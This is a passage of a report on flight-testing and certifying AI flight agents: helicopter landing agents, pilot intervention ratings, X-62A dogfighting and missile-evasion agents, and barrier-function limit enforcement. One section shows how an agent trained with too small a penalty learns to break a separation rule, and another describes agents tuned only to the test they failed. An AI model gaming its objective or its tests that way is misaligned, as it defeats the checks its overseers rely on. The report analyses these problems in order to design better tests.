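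Costello's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes how a person qualifies. A candidate needs at least 500 flight hours and must pass an oral examination, typically two hours long, in which senior officers pose situations that the manuals don't cover. One commanding officer's scenario had no right answer. The commanding officer must also trust the candidate's judgement.

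The study does not report any flights by a corrected agent after its verdict. A retest would first require a change in how the agent handles shrubs, but simply allowing taller obstacles would be unsafe, because a helicopter that lands with one skid on a rock can pivot around it and roll over. Costello and colleagues point out that a thin bush may be acceptable where a small rock is not, so the agent would have to recognise what an object is as well as measure it. For this, they suggest better sensors and training on images.

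The retest would therefore need shrubs, rocks of the same height, and rocks partly hidden by shrubs. Testers would have to count good sites the agent rejected separately from bad sites it accepted, because correcting the first error could easily cause the second. They would also need sandbag markers, landing areas with people and roads nearby, and places the developers had never seen. Regression tests would repeat the equipment cases, the slopes and the golf cart.

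A single pilot judged the agent's choice of landing site on all 15 desert flights, and another pilot might have been more or less willing to land among the bushes. It would help to have several pilots rate each site before they see the agent's choice.

### Clearing an agent only within limits

Costello proposed that the Navy could clear an agent based on what it will not do. Officials would use the SWEEP checks to define an envelope. Within that envelope, the agent could choose any landing spot, even if nobody could predict which one. If it reached a limit, it would have to switch to a response fixed in advance.

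| Stage | What the agent checks | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | There is more fuel than it needs to reach a safe landing field | Return to base |
| Choosing a site | The site passes SWEEP | Go back to the start and try another site |
| Planning the approach | There is a clear route within the helicopter's fuel and performance | Go back to the start |
| Flying to a hover over the site | SWEEP still holds | Fly the escape route and start again |
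| Descending to the ground | SWEEP still holds | Fly the escape route and start again |

Before an approach, the agent makes eight yes-or-no assessments. The helicopter may proceed only if all eight answers are yes, which is one of 256 possible combinations. Costello wrote the conditions in a language that theorem-proving software could check, and tried them on 11 imaginary landing sites. The site that met every condition passed, and the other ten each failed because of a single fault. He acknowledged that this was a preliminary example and not a formal verification of flight software.

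The clearance depends on Costello's list of the conditions for a safe landing. Nobody can list everything a helicopter might find on the ground, but the agent does not need to identify an unfamiliar object. If it detects something too tall in the way, it doesn't land. The shrubs and the sandbags surprised the designers, and each time the agent rejected the spot, which was inconvenient but safe.

A landing spot can be dangerous without breaking any of the listed conditions. On the first Quantico flight, two spots passed every check although one was too close to a road and the other too close to people. SWEEP is a memory aid for pilots, who do not need a checklist to tell them to avoid landing beside a crowd. An agent needs that rule in writing, along with any others that pilots follow without thinking.

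The envelope also depends on accurate information. Costello assumed that the sensors would give the agent an adequate picture and that the agent would correctly sort obstacles into threats and non-threats. The failure in the desert was an error in this sorting. Four senior naval officers agreed that his procedure adequately modelled a qualified pilot's behaviour, but only if the assumptions held. Costello separately simulated 729 combinations of radar and infrared error, but those simulations did not test whether lidar can distinguish a bush from a rock.

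Finally, the fixed response has to be safe too. Flying away is usually a good response to a doubtful landing site, but not after an engine failure or when fuel is nearly gone. In the X-47B example from Bowers and Thomas, software kept aborting landings as the fuel ran down. This shows how a cautious rule can create a hazard if the aircraft applies it too often.

The proposal therefore supports a narrow clearance, for known types of terrain where testers have checked the sensors, and with enough fuel to leave. It cannot show that the agent would cope elsewhere, and Costello and colleagues did not claim that it could. They wanted an agent to also demonstrate the mission in unplanned conditions before anyone authorised it to replace a pilot's judgement. Each surprise would add a condition to the envelope, and testers would then have to repeat earlier landings to check that the agent could still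 find somewhere to land.

### From handling qualities to pilot interventions

The helicopter study recorded no safety aborts, although the safety pilot had taken over several times, for reasons that ranged from people near the landing spot to a wish to park closer to visiting officers. A count of aborts omits these interventions. Joslin, a former Marine Corps and FAA test pilot who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed a standard way to record occasions when a pilot stepped in and nothing bad followed. He gave the talk, *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, to flight testers in Fort Worth, Texas, on 6 May 2026, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Workshop Presentation Program* (2026).

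Joslin argued that accident and incident systems classify pilots' errors in detail but have no standard category for their successes. A flight tester who has to rescue an aircraft from its automation may note the rescue in a report or mention it at a safety meeting, but five years later nobody remembers it.

He modelled his scale on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969 to rate how easily an aircraft handles. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, performs adequately with a tolerable workload, and is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1, for excellent, to 10, for an aircraft that will go out of control during part of the task. Costello and colleagues had cited the history of handling qualities as a precedent, because designers in the 1920s and 1930s doubted that they could turn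 pilots' opinions into objective standards.

Cooper-Harper rates how well the pilot and aircraft perform together, so a skilled pilot can partly make up for a poor aircraft. Joslin's scale focuses on what the automation got wrong or left undone. His article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) sets out the scale's three questions. The first is whether the pilot intervened. If so, the second is whether the flight could continue using normal procedures. If it could not, the third is whether the aircraft or any person was in danger.

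| Condition | What the pilot's action avoided | Rating with an existing procedure | Rating with an improvised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inconvenience, with no effect on safety | 1 | 2 |
| Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency | Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

An improvised procedure can be a modified version of an existing one or entirely new. It gets a higher rating because the pilot had to do something that wasn't in the manual and so may not be in the agent's software either. The ratings only show order, so a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3.

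The middle row covers abnormal conditions, which Defense Acquisition Magazine defines as ones in which nobody is in danger, even though the consequence the pilot avoids can include minor injury. Two raters could disagree about such a case, and Joslin did not report testing whether different people give the same event the same rating.

### What the trial of the scale found

Joslin wanted to try the scale on flight test records but could not get them, because many are proprietary or identify the people involved. He instead used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US collection of voluntary reports from airline pilots, general aviation pilots and others. A search for words related to "automation" and "intervention" produced 139 reports. He read them and removed the irrelevant ones, along with cases in which pilots corrected their own or each other's mistakes, or in which pilots and air traffic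 controllers corrected one another.

The remaining reports dated from the 1980s to 2024, were rated from 1 to 5, and were split roughly evenly between normal and emergency conditions. In a report rated 1, the aircraft reached 270 knots at 7,000 feet, where the US limit is 250, and the pilot had to slow it down. In one rated 3, the aircraft would have exceeded its own speed limit if the pilot had not acted. In one rated 5, the automated guidance showed the aircraft correctly lined up to land when it was about to miss the runway.

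These results show that one researcher could apply the scale to written accounts of real flights. They cannot show how often pilots have to intervene when using automation, because pilots choose what to report and nobody counts the uneventful flights. Joslin assumed that the reports were truthful and a reasonable substitute for test records, but nobody checks them for accuracy. Airline crews also write them from memory, whereas test crews expect trouble, follow written abort limits and have instruments recording the aircraft.

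The three questions would probably give the helicopter's water delivery a 1, since the pilot landed normally and avoided only inconvenience. But in his talk Joslin added that any intervention during take-off, departure, approach or landing belongs at the top level, however simple the pilot's action. That rule would give the water delivery at least a 5. It makes sense for an airliner 50 feet above a runway, but in a programme that tests only landings it would put nearly every intervention at the same level. A team could avoid this by recording the phase of flight separately and basing the rating on what would probably have happened without the intervention.

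Joslin told an audience member that, in a normal test flight, someone who is not flying should fill in the scale's card as soon as the event happens and bring it to the debriefing. That would be practical for programmes with safety pilots on board, such as the X-62A. Joslin said the scale also applies to uncrewed aircraft.

The scale has no rule for which ratings require a retest. Defense Acquisition Magazine suggests using the severity of what the pilot avoided to decide whether to change the software, fly more tests or do both. A team could decide before flying that any rating of 5 or 6 stops that line of testing until engineers have corrected the agent, and that a cluster of 1s triggers a review. The desert landings would have triggered the review because the safety pilot kept taking over for the same reason, even though no single takeover looked serious.

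Joslin also wants testers to check whether each intervention was justified, since a pilot can take over needlessly and even make the flight less safe. As with TACE's watchdog, testers can't see what the agent would have done after a takeover. Testers could load the aircraft's recorded position and speed into a simulator and let the agent continue from there, to see whether it would have corrected itself.

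## Updating and reflying AI agents on the X-62A fighter

The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A, a converted F-16, from Edwards with a safety pilot on board. To allow quick second attempts, engineers routinely put flight data back into the simulator, and they can have a corrected agent flying again within hours. The helicopter study, by contrast, ended with a verdict and no second attempt.

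Its best-known work was for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), begun in 2019, taught agents to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Colonel Valpiani told reporters in April 2024 that dogfighting suited the purpose because it is dangerous but has well-known rules that testers could measure an agent against. US crews call these training rules, and they limit such things as how close together and how low aircraft may fly in practice combat.

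Each version of an agent learns in simulation, passes checks against flight limits and training rules, and goes through a ground test. It then flies with safety pilots, who discuss its behaviour with the engineers afterwards. If they find a fault, the cycle begins again with a corrected agent.

### Safety trips and immature software

An agent on the X-62A has control only while the aircraft stays within more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication. If the aircraft nears any of these limits, a safety trip steadies it and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and did not change it in 2022, when they upgraded the jet's computers to run machine-learning software.

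The limits leave the safety pilot room to recover. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the X-62A confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle, and that after a trip the jet flies like an ordinary F-16 again. Calspan, which supports the jet's operations, says its simulation software runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that a pilot almost has to take a breath after a trip, because things still look bad at first and improve slowly. Suppose an agent is diving at 500 knots, 30 degrees nose-down, when the jet trips at 10,000 feet. If a 5 g recovery starts one second later, the jet descends for more than four seconds after the trip and loses about 1,150 feet.

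Gray said that every flight test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. This is the main argument for flying immature software on the jet. The trip only has to detect that the aircraft is near a limit, whatever the cause, so it works equally well against a bad tactic, a coding error and a network that learned the wrong behaviour. Unlike the XQ-58A's trip, it also has a long record, having protected experiments on the X-62A for more than two decades before an agent took control.

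The comparison with a normal F-16 is less reassuring in a dogfight, because an agent no more dangerous than a human pilot in mock combat could still collide with another aircraft. Valpiani himself called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" and cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over a few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

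Published descriptions also differ on how far the trips protect other aircraft. The Air Current describes a system that keeps the jet within a safe operating envelope. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* also describes code to help avoid collisions and restrict the use of weapons. The XQ-58A's automatic protections did not appear to monitor distance from other aircraft, so a team relying on the X-62A's trips near a crewed jet would need to know which description is right.

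A trip also ends the test point, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* treats this as a reason to develop software that intervenes more gently.

### Teaching an agent the training rules

In August 2020, the first well-known ACE agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five matches. The Washington Times (2024), drawing on a DARPA video, reported that nobody had yet trained it to obey the rules that keep pilots safe. The score was therefore evidence of tactical skill in a simulator, but not evidence that anyone could fly safely alongside the agent.

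Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the simulations in which the agents consistently beat human pilots also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it. Developers added structural limits before live flights began. They also trained and tested the agents on avoiding the ground and other aircraft, following combat training rules, and keeping a clear line of fire, according to a Pentagon text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The Pentagon described this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team had test results but no mathematical proof.

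Developers usually train a network to obey a rule by deducting points when it breaks the rule. Suppose a simulated kill earns 100 points. An agent that stays at least 1,000 feet from its opponent wins 80% of its fights, and one that cuts inside 1,000 feet wins 95%. If the penalty for cutting inside is 10 points, the agent that breaks the rule averages 85 points and the other averages 80, so training will favour breaking the rule. A 20-point penalty lowers the rule-breaker's average to 75, so training will favour keeping the distance. A very large penalty can make the agent stop fighting. Testers therefore need to count breaches separately, because a high total score can hide them.

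Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied ACE agents, describes some of its own criteria in *Autonomy for the World*. The company says an agent had to win more than 90% of the simulated fights it began with the advantage and survive more than 90% of those it began on the defensive. The company also scored how smoothly the agent flew, how efficiently it used g, and how accurately it aimed its gun.

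Separate safety criteria required a fight to stop, with the call "knock it off", if an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Shield AI says near-zero safety violations were a top priority. A tester can score violations of the two distance limits, but "near-zero" is too vague to serve as a pass mark.

An agent that met these standards in simulation then had to run on real aircraft hardware on the ground. This stage can expose faults that a purely digital simulation might miss, such as a command that arrives late or in the wrong units, but it cannot show how the agent will fly against a person.

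### An agent that closed in too fast

On early test flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent was too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built this constraint into the agent's training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

Shield AI does not give the rule itself, but a simple version shows how one could work:

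maximum closing speed = (distance − 1,000 feet) / 20 seconds

At 3,000 feet from its target, the agent could close at up to 100 feet a second, or about 59 knots. At 2,000 feet it would have to slow to about 30 knots, and at 1,000 feet it could not close at all. An agent closing at a steady 200 knots would cover the distance from 3,000 feet to 1,000 in about six seconds. Under the rule, it would need about 28 seconds just to reach 1,500 feet, giving both crews time to notice a mistake.

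Shield AI doesn't say that the agent came within 1,000 feet during those early flights, so it may have met every written criterion and still worried the pilots. If so, the criteria were at fault as well as the agent, because a minimum distance doesn't limit how fast an aircraft may approach it. The team turned the pilots' complaint into a number that it could test on the next flight.

The correction also worked against the agent's other targets. Closing quickly can win a fight sooner, so an agent that closed more slowly might fall below the 90% mark. Engineers had to train for closing speed and the other targets together, and checking only the closing speed could have led to flying an agent that was safer but much worse at fighting.

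The company gives no closing speeds from before or after the change, and it is describing its own product. But a company has little reason to invent such a fault, and this is the clearest published example of a complete cycle of complaint, constraint and reflight on the X-62A.

### From simulated opponents to head-on passes

After the simulations, agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights from 1 to 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). ACE shared the jet with an AFRL programme on long-range combat, and engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. All the opponents were simulated, but the agents had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

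Hefron reported no major issues in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), though he acknowledged some differences from the simulations. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it because the X-62A was available, which Hefron said saved a year or more. The first real aircraft these agents flew was therefore a full-sized fighter, which made the programme more dependent on the safety trips.

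ACE had flown 21 test flights by September 2023, in three separate periods. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official count of changes, which is more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. Valpiani told Aerospace America that engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the jet was taxiing or already airborne.

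Lines of code are a poor measure of how much an agent's behaviour changed. Retraining can alter every weight in a neural network without changing any code, and a one-line change to a penalty can produce an agent that flies very differently. The total does show that the software changed greatly between the first flight and the last.

In September 2023 the X-62A began fighting a crewed F-16. The agent first flew defensively, then offensively, and finally met the other jet nearly head-on. This order probably reflects who controlled the distance between the jets. A human attacker behind the defending agent can break off, but when the agent attacks, the crewed jet depends on it to keep its distance. In a head-on pass, both crews have very little time to correct anything.

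The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the X-62A was flying at Mach 2, but 1,200 miles per hour makes more sense as the closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600. At that rate, the gap shrinks by 1,760 feet every second.

Suppose the two jets are on parallel tracks 2,000 feet apart when the agent turns towards the other at 5 g. It needs about 3.6 seconds to close half of that distance, so it would have to start turning when the jets were still about a nautical mile apart. A swerve in the last second would move it less than 100 feet sideways. The safety pilot therefore has to catch the mistake while the other jet still looks far away, and testers have to study the agent's whole approach as well as its closest point.

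### Reported breaches and unexpected choices

The programme reported no breaches in flight. A speaker in the DARPA video, quoted by TWZ, said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. Kohler wrote that pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same about the flights leading up to them.

These statements come from the organisations that ran the tests, and they cover less than they seem to. A pilot's decision to switch off an agent is different from an automatic trip, and Kohler does not say how often automatic trips occurred. People can also see something wrong when there has been no breach, as the complaint about closing speed shows.

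The sources also differ slightly on distance. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A for an hour of mock combat against a crewed F-16. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, reported that the two jets raced "within 1,000 feet of each other". Taken literally, that distance would have broken the limit that Shield AI describes, but it may be a reporter's approximation, or the crews may have been using a different limit that day. A recorded flight path would settle the matter.

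The agents' win-loss record in the 2023 dogfights remains secret. Officials withheld it citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Copp later reported that some versions of the agents were already beating human pilots. The record matters for judging safety because an agent can avoid breaking rules by fighting cautiously. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents obeyed the rules while flying as aggressively as a human opponent would.

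The agents could still be unpredictable despite their clean record. In December 2024 Brigadier General Doug Wickert, who commanded the 412th Test Wing at Edwards, told reporters that AI pilots still made "unexpected" choices in flight tests. In Defense One's *Robot reality check*, he attributed this to a gap between the digital world and the real one. He gave no examples, so his remark does not establish that any of the choices was unsafe. It does suggest that, after two years of overnight corrections, simulation still did not reliably predict what an agent would do.

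Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for systems on which safe flight depends. An ACE agent that met the developers' pass marks and followed the training rules could go on to its next test flight, but no number of good flights would have cleared it for ordinary service.

### Missile evasion in 2025

The Test Pilot School's next published example, Have Remy, used a simulated threat. The project ran through 2025, and the school's students worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, on agents that would dodge surface-to-air missiles. Aerospace America interviewed the participants in 2026.

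Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and ran them through simplified, randomised simulations. The best moved on to more realistic simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. At least five agents flew the real aircraft, over about six flights in the autumn of 2025.

The crew took off by hand, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet. The agent flew until it dodged the simulated missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety parameters. The crew then took over and could set up another run. The students wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to a real jet. They were not trying to show that the agent always escaped, since some scenarios made escape impossible.

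It usually did, according to Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot who took part. But First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, described one left turn that surprised the crew. The agent banked right and pushed the nose away from the cockpit, so the wings pulled the jet to the left while the crew floated out of their seats. The turn ended in a dive.

This behaviour is hard to score. The agent may have found a good way to dodge a missile, and Wang doesn't say that it broke a limit. However, fighters and their crews tolerate much less negative g than positive g, and a safety pilot hanging in the straps may be slower to reach the controls. If a team can show how the manoeuvre could lead to a loss in this way, it should set a limit on negative g before the next flight, and otherwise it can treat the manoeuvre as merely unpleasant.

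Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026), a company account, calls the work between flights "Fly-Fix-Fly". Engineers recreated an agent's real behaviour in simulation, then developed, debugged and tested an update within hours before sending it to the jet. The company reports more than 100 test points.

It does not describe a particular fault, its correction or the result of the repeat test. The Aviationist noted that it was unclear whether the team had repeated the cycle or gone from training to flight only once. There is therefore good evidence that Lockheed Martin could update an agent within hours, but weaker evidence that an agent failed a test point, was changed and then passed.

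### Live intercepts in 2026

In both ACE and Have Remy, the agent received clean information about its opponent or the missile. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, listed the lack of real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the X-62A's shortcomings.

HAVE HEAT dealt with the first of these in April 2026. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a T-38 training jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered towards an intercept position. The agents flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), which is again the company's own account. Kohler's article for the Air Force, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the live intercepts but gives no number.

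Lockheed Martin does not say how many intercepts the team attempted, how close the jets came, or whether the T-38 tried to get away. It describes the infrared data as classified, which limits what outsiders can learn about tracking errors. Those errors affect safety as well as performance. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction more easily than its distance, and if the T-38 is 4,000 feet away but the agent's estimate is 6,000, the agent will slow down too late. A change to the sensor's software could therefore call for a retest of the agent, even if the agent itself is unchanged.

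Kohler reports that within three months the team finished all its ground testing for HAVE HEAT and for HAVE HOLIDAYS, a parallel programme that tried out software for enforcing limits.

### Fast updates and regression testing

A programme with three months of ground testing can correct an agent within hours only if the corrected agent does not have to repeat all the tests. It is reasonable not to repeat checks on wiring or on the connection between the pod and the computer, since retraining does not affect these. Skipping tests of the agent's behaviour is harder to justify, because retraining to correct one fault can cause another.

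Repeating every test in the air would take too many flights. Have Remy flew about 17 test points per flight, so reflying all 100 would have taken another six flights after every correction. HAVE HEAT flew three or four intercepts per flight, and repeating all 27 would have doubled the campaign. Even then, each test point would have been repeated only once, and real confidence would take many more repeats.

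A team that updates its agent overnight therefore has to do most of its regression testing in simulation. Shield AI says its agents complete millions of simulated fights a day, so 10,000 would take minutes. The table uses invented numbers to show what such a test might find after a correction to closing speed.

| Breach in 10,000 simulated fights | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Came within 1,000 feet of the opponent | 40 | 6 |
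| Went below 10,000 feet | 5 | 31 |

The correction worked but introduced a new fault. A fighter loses speed when it turns hard and often regains it by descending. An agent that closes in more slowly may take longer to win and so finish the fight lower. Engineers who looked only at the first row would have sent a worse agent to the aircraft, because total breaches of separation and height would have fallen from 45 to 37 while the risk near the ground had risen sixfold.

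If simulation failed to predict how the old version of the agent would fly, it may also fail to predict how the new one will. Pilots noticed the agent's fast approach in flight, after the agent had passed its checks, and Shield AI itself says that simulated and real flight do not match one-to-one.

Lockheed Martin first reproduces the fault in simulation. If the simulated agent makes the same mistake as the real one under the same conditions, the engineers have probably captured the cause and can test a correction in the simulator. If it flies normally, they know that the simulator is missing something. This is a sensible safeguard, but a simulator that reproduces one fault correctly may still be inaccurate at other heights or speeds, where regression tests are meant to reveal problems. The Have Remy students also gave feedback on software that monitors how well an agent's real behaviour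 matches its simulated behaviour, which could help engineers find where the simulator is inaccurate.

An official from the Air Force laboratory's programme gave a different answer after the December 2022 flights. According to AFRL, he considered the design of the safety trips key, because the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". On this argument, a regression does little harm, because if a correction makes the agent dive too steeply, a safety trip activates, the safety pilot recovers the jet, and the engineers learn from the failure.

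This argument is persuasive for the X-62A, largely because the trips stay the same while the agents change, so engineers can replace an agent every night without proving the protection again. But it concerns the safety of the next flight and doesn't show that the updated agent is as good as the old one in other respects. It also depends on the trips covering whatever has gone wrong, which is least certain for a turn towards another aircraft.

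The speed of the updates is also in tension with the Air Force Test Center's rule about understanding a surprising result before flying again. Retraining can make a behaviour disappear without anyone learning why it occurred. A team may tolerate that on a jet with safety trips and a pilot, but it would be much less acceptable on an uncrewed aircraft without the same protection. Wickert said that software from the X-62A would inform the Air Force's new combat drones but not go straight into them.

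### Tuning an agent to the test it failed

A fast update cycle also tempts engineers to train an agent on the exact test point it failed. Suppose an agent fails when it starts 3,000 feet behind a crewed jet. Engineers could retrain it overnight on a million simulated runs of that situation, and it would probably pass in the morning. It might still fail from 4,000 feet, or against a jet that turns the other way. Passing the repeated test would look like proof of a correction, even though the agent had only learned to handle one situation.

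The test teams' descriptions of their training partly answer this. In Have Remy, engineers varied the simulated conditions so that an agent could not succeed by memorising one of them. Wang told Aerospace America that agents "must learn to adapt", and that the hope was for the real world to fall within the range they had practised. Hefron said that the ACE team flew its test points from varying starting conditions and against various simulated opponents. Shield AI trains its agents against a league of opponents that improve along with them.

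Randomised training prepares an agent only for the conditions that engineers think to vary. If they vary the engine's thrust by 10% either way but always assume that the controls respond in a tenth of a second, an agent may cope with a weak engine and still fly badly on a jet whose controls take three-tenths. More runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem, so an engineer would have to notice the longer delay in the flight data and add it to the simulation.

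Shield AI's constraint tied closing speed to distance at every range. Because it addressed a general fault, it was less likely to produce an agent that behaved well only from one starting point. A team could check this by repeating the failed test point, then flying several similar ones that the agent had not practised, such as starting from a higher altitude or against a faster target.

It also helps if the people who choose those extra test points did not train the agent. ACE had some of this separation, since several companies and a university laboratory supplied agents and the school's students had a major part in designing the tests. Have Remy had less. According to Lockheed Martin, which presents this as an achievement, the students defined the scenario, shaped the training and evaluated the result. That arrangement taught future test pilots how an agent develops. For a retest after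 a safety-of-flight failure, a stricter team would withhold some test points from the engineers and the students who had helped train the agent until the corrected version was ready to fly.

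## Testing software that enforces limits on the X-62A

When a safety trip on the X-62A works, it takes control of the jet away from the agent, so testers learn little about how the agent flies close to a limit. Several groups have therefore developed software that lets the agent keep flying and alters only its unsafe commands. Much of this software uses control barrier functions, which mathematically restrict how quickly an aircraft can use up its safety margin. Engineers can add these functions to an existing control system without redesigning it, as Autenrieb (2025) explains in *Quadratic programming approach to flight envelope protection using control barrier functions*.

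### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The method starts with a quantity, h, that is positive while the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude floor, h can be the aircraft's height above the floor. The software then enforces one rule:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The margin may grow at any rate, but it may shrink no faster than its current value multiplied by γ (gamma), a number that engineers choose.

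If γ is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 500 feet above the floor may descend at up to 50 feet per second. At 100 feet the maximum is 10 feet per second, and at the floor it is zero. An aircraft that starts at 500 feet and always descends as fast as the rule allows will be about 184 feet above the floor after 10 seconds and 25 feet above it after 30, and will keep getting closer without ever going through it.

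If an agent at 500 feet commands a descent of 30 feet per second, the software passes the command on unchanged. If the agent commands 80 feet per second, the software reduces it to 50, the closest permitted value. The XQ-58A's command limiters, by contrast, capped each command at a fixed value, however close the aircraft was to danger.

A larger γ lets the agent descend faster but requires harder braking later. An aircraft descending at the maximum allowed rate has to slow its descent by γ² × h. At 500 feet, that is 5 feet per second squared when γ is 0.1, or about a sixth of a g. When γ is 0.5, the aircraft may descend at 250 feet per second but must slow at 125 feet per second squared, or nearly 4 g. A value that suits a fighter could therefore be useless on a drone that cannot pull up as hard.

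The simple closing-speed rule used to illustrate Shield AI's correction has the same form, where h is the distance beyond 1,000 feet and γ is 0.05 per second. Shield AI trained the agent to follow its constraint, which makes violations unlikely but still possible. A barrier function works outside the agent, so it applies even if the agent has learned the wrong behaviour.

### When the controls act on acceleration

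A pilot or agent cannot change the descent rate instantly. Pulling back on the stick increases the load factor, which accelerates the aircraft upwards and gradually slows the descent. Software that waited until the aircraft reached the maximum descent rate would act too late to keep it within the limit.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, describe an extended barrier function that also takes account of how fast the aircraft is approaching the limit:

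extended h = h + (rate of change of h) / γ

An aircraft 500 feet above the floor and descending at 30 feet per second has an extended h of 500 − 300, or 200 feet. The software applies the original rule to this new quantity. For an altitude floor, the result is a minimum upward acceleration:

upward acceleration ≥ 2γ × descent rate − γ² × height above the floor

An aircraft descending at 30 feet per second at 500 feet must already be slowing its descent by 1 foot per second squared, although the simpler rule would not have required any change. At 50 feet per second, it must slow its descent by 5 feet per second squared. At 20 feet per second, the agent may still increase its rate of descent slightly.

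This protection works only if the aircraft starts with enough margin. If the crew switches the software on at 500 feet while the aircraft is descending at 150 feet per second, the extended h is −1,000. Even if the aircraft then follows the minimum acceleration exactly, it will go through the floor five seconds later. A team therefore has to check the rate of descent as well as the height before it gives an agent control.

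The aircraft must also be able to carry out the commands. Molnar and colleagues left control limits out of their basic method and acknowledged that simply capping the commands would lose the formal guarantee of safety.

In one simulation, an aircraft flew straight at a vertical boundary, and the software commanded it to slow down and stop before reaching it. This command satisfied the mathematics but was useless, because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. An aeroplane has to roll before it can turn, but the extended barrier function included only position and velocity, not bank angle, so the software could not use roll. The researchers corrected this by adding a term for the difference between the aircraft's actual turning rate and the rate it needed. In the next simulation, the aircraft avoided another aircraft and two boundaries by accelerating, climbing and turning.

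Molnar and colleagues then tried the corrected method on a detailed simulation of the X-62A, flown by a neural network. The network headed towards another aircraft, and the software steered the jet clear. The simulator also monitored other limits, such as load factor and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), and ended the run if the jet broke one. The mathematics covered the distance between the aircraft but not these other limits, which the jet stayed within only because the researchers tuned the software. A retrained network might need different tuning.

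### How Guardrails shares control

Guardrails, a related system, has flown on the real X-62A. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, published in March 2026, describes how it accounts for the limits of the controls. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment. On the X-62A, the manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was quicker. The aircraft's current margin is the smallest margin predicted at any point in the manoeuvre, so an aircraft well inside its airspace has no margin left if it is flying too fast to turn back before the boundary.

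Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The share λ (lambda) is e^(−β × margin), where β sets how sharply the software takes over. The table uses invented numbers. In it, the margin is in seconds, β is 0.1 per second, the pilot is rolling towards a boundary at 30 degrees per second, and the backup command is to roll away at 10 degrees per second.

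| Margin | Software's share of control | Roll command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5% | 28 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 10 seconds | 37% | 15 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 2 seconds | 82% | 3 degrees per second away |
| 0 | 100% | 10 degrees per second away |

A pilot flying with Guardrails can continue along a boundary for minutes and regain control by turning away, unlike an agent that TACE has disconnected.

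The software makes its predictions with a simplified model that treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and does not track changes in airspeed. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is upright. These simplifications are reasonable for a pilot flying planned test points, but an agent in a dogfight may be upside down when it reaches a limit.

### Deliberate attempts to break the limits

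The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot gave the commands on all of them and was told to try to break the limits. The limits were a load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a virtual boundary, or geofence.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load briefly exceeded them by a fraction of a g |
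| Altitude | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The jet stayed between them but bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The jet turned parallel to the geofence and stayed inside |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about 5 degrees nose-down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees, pulled up and stayed within both limits |
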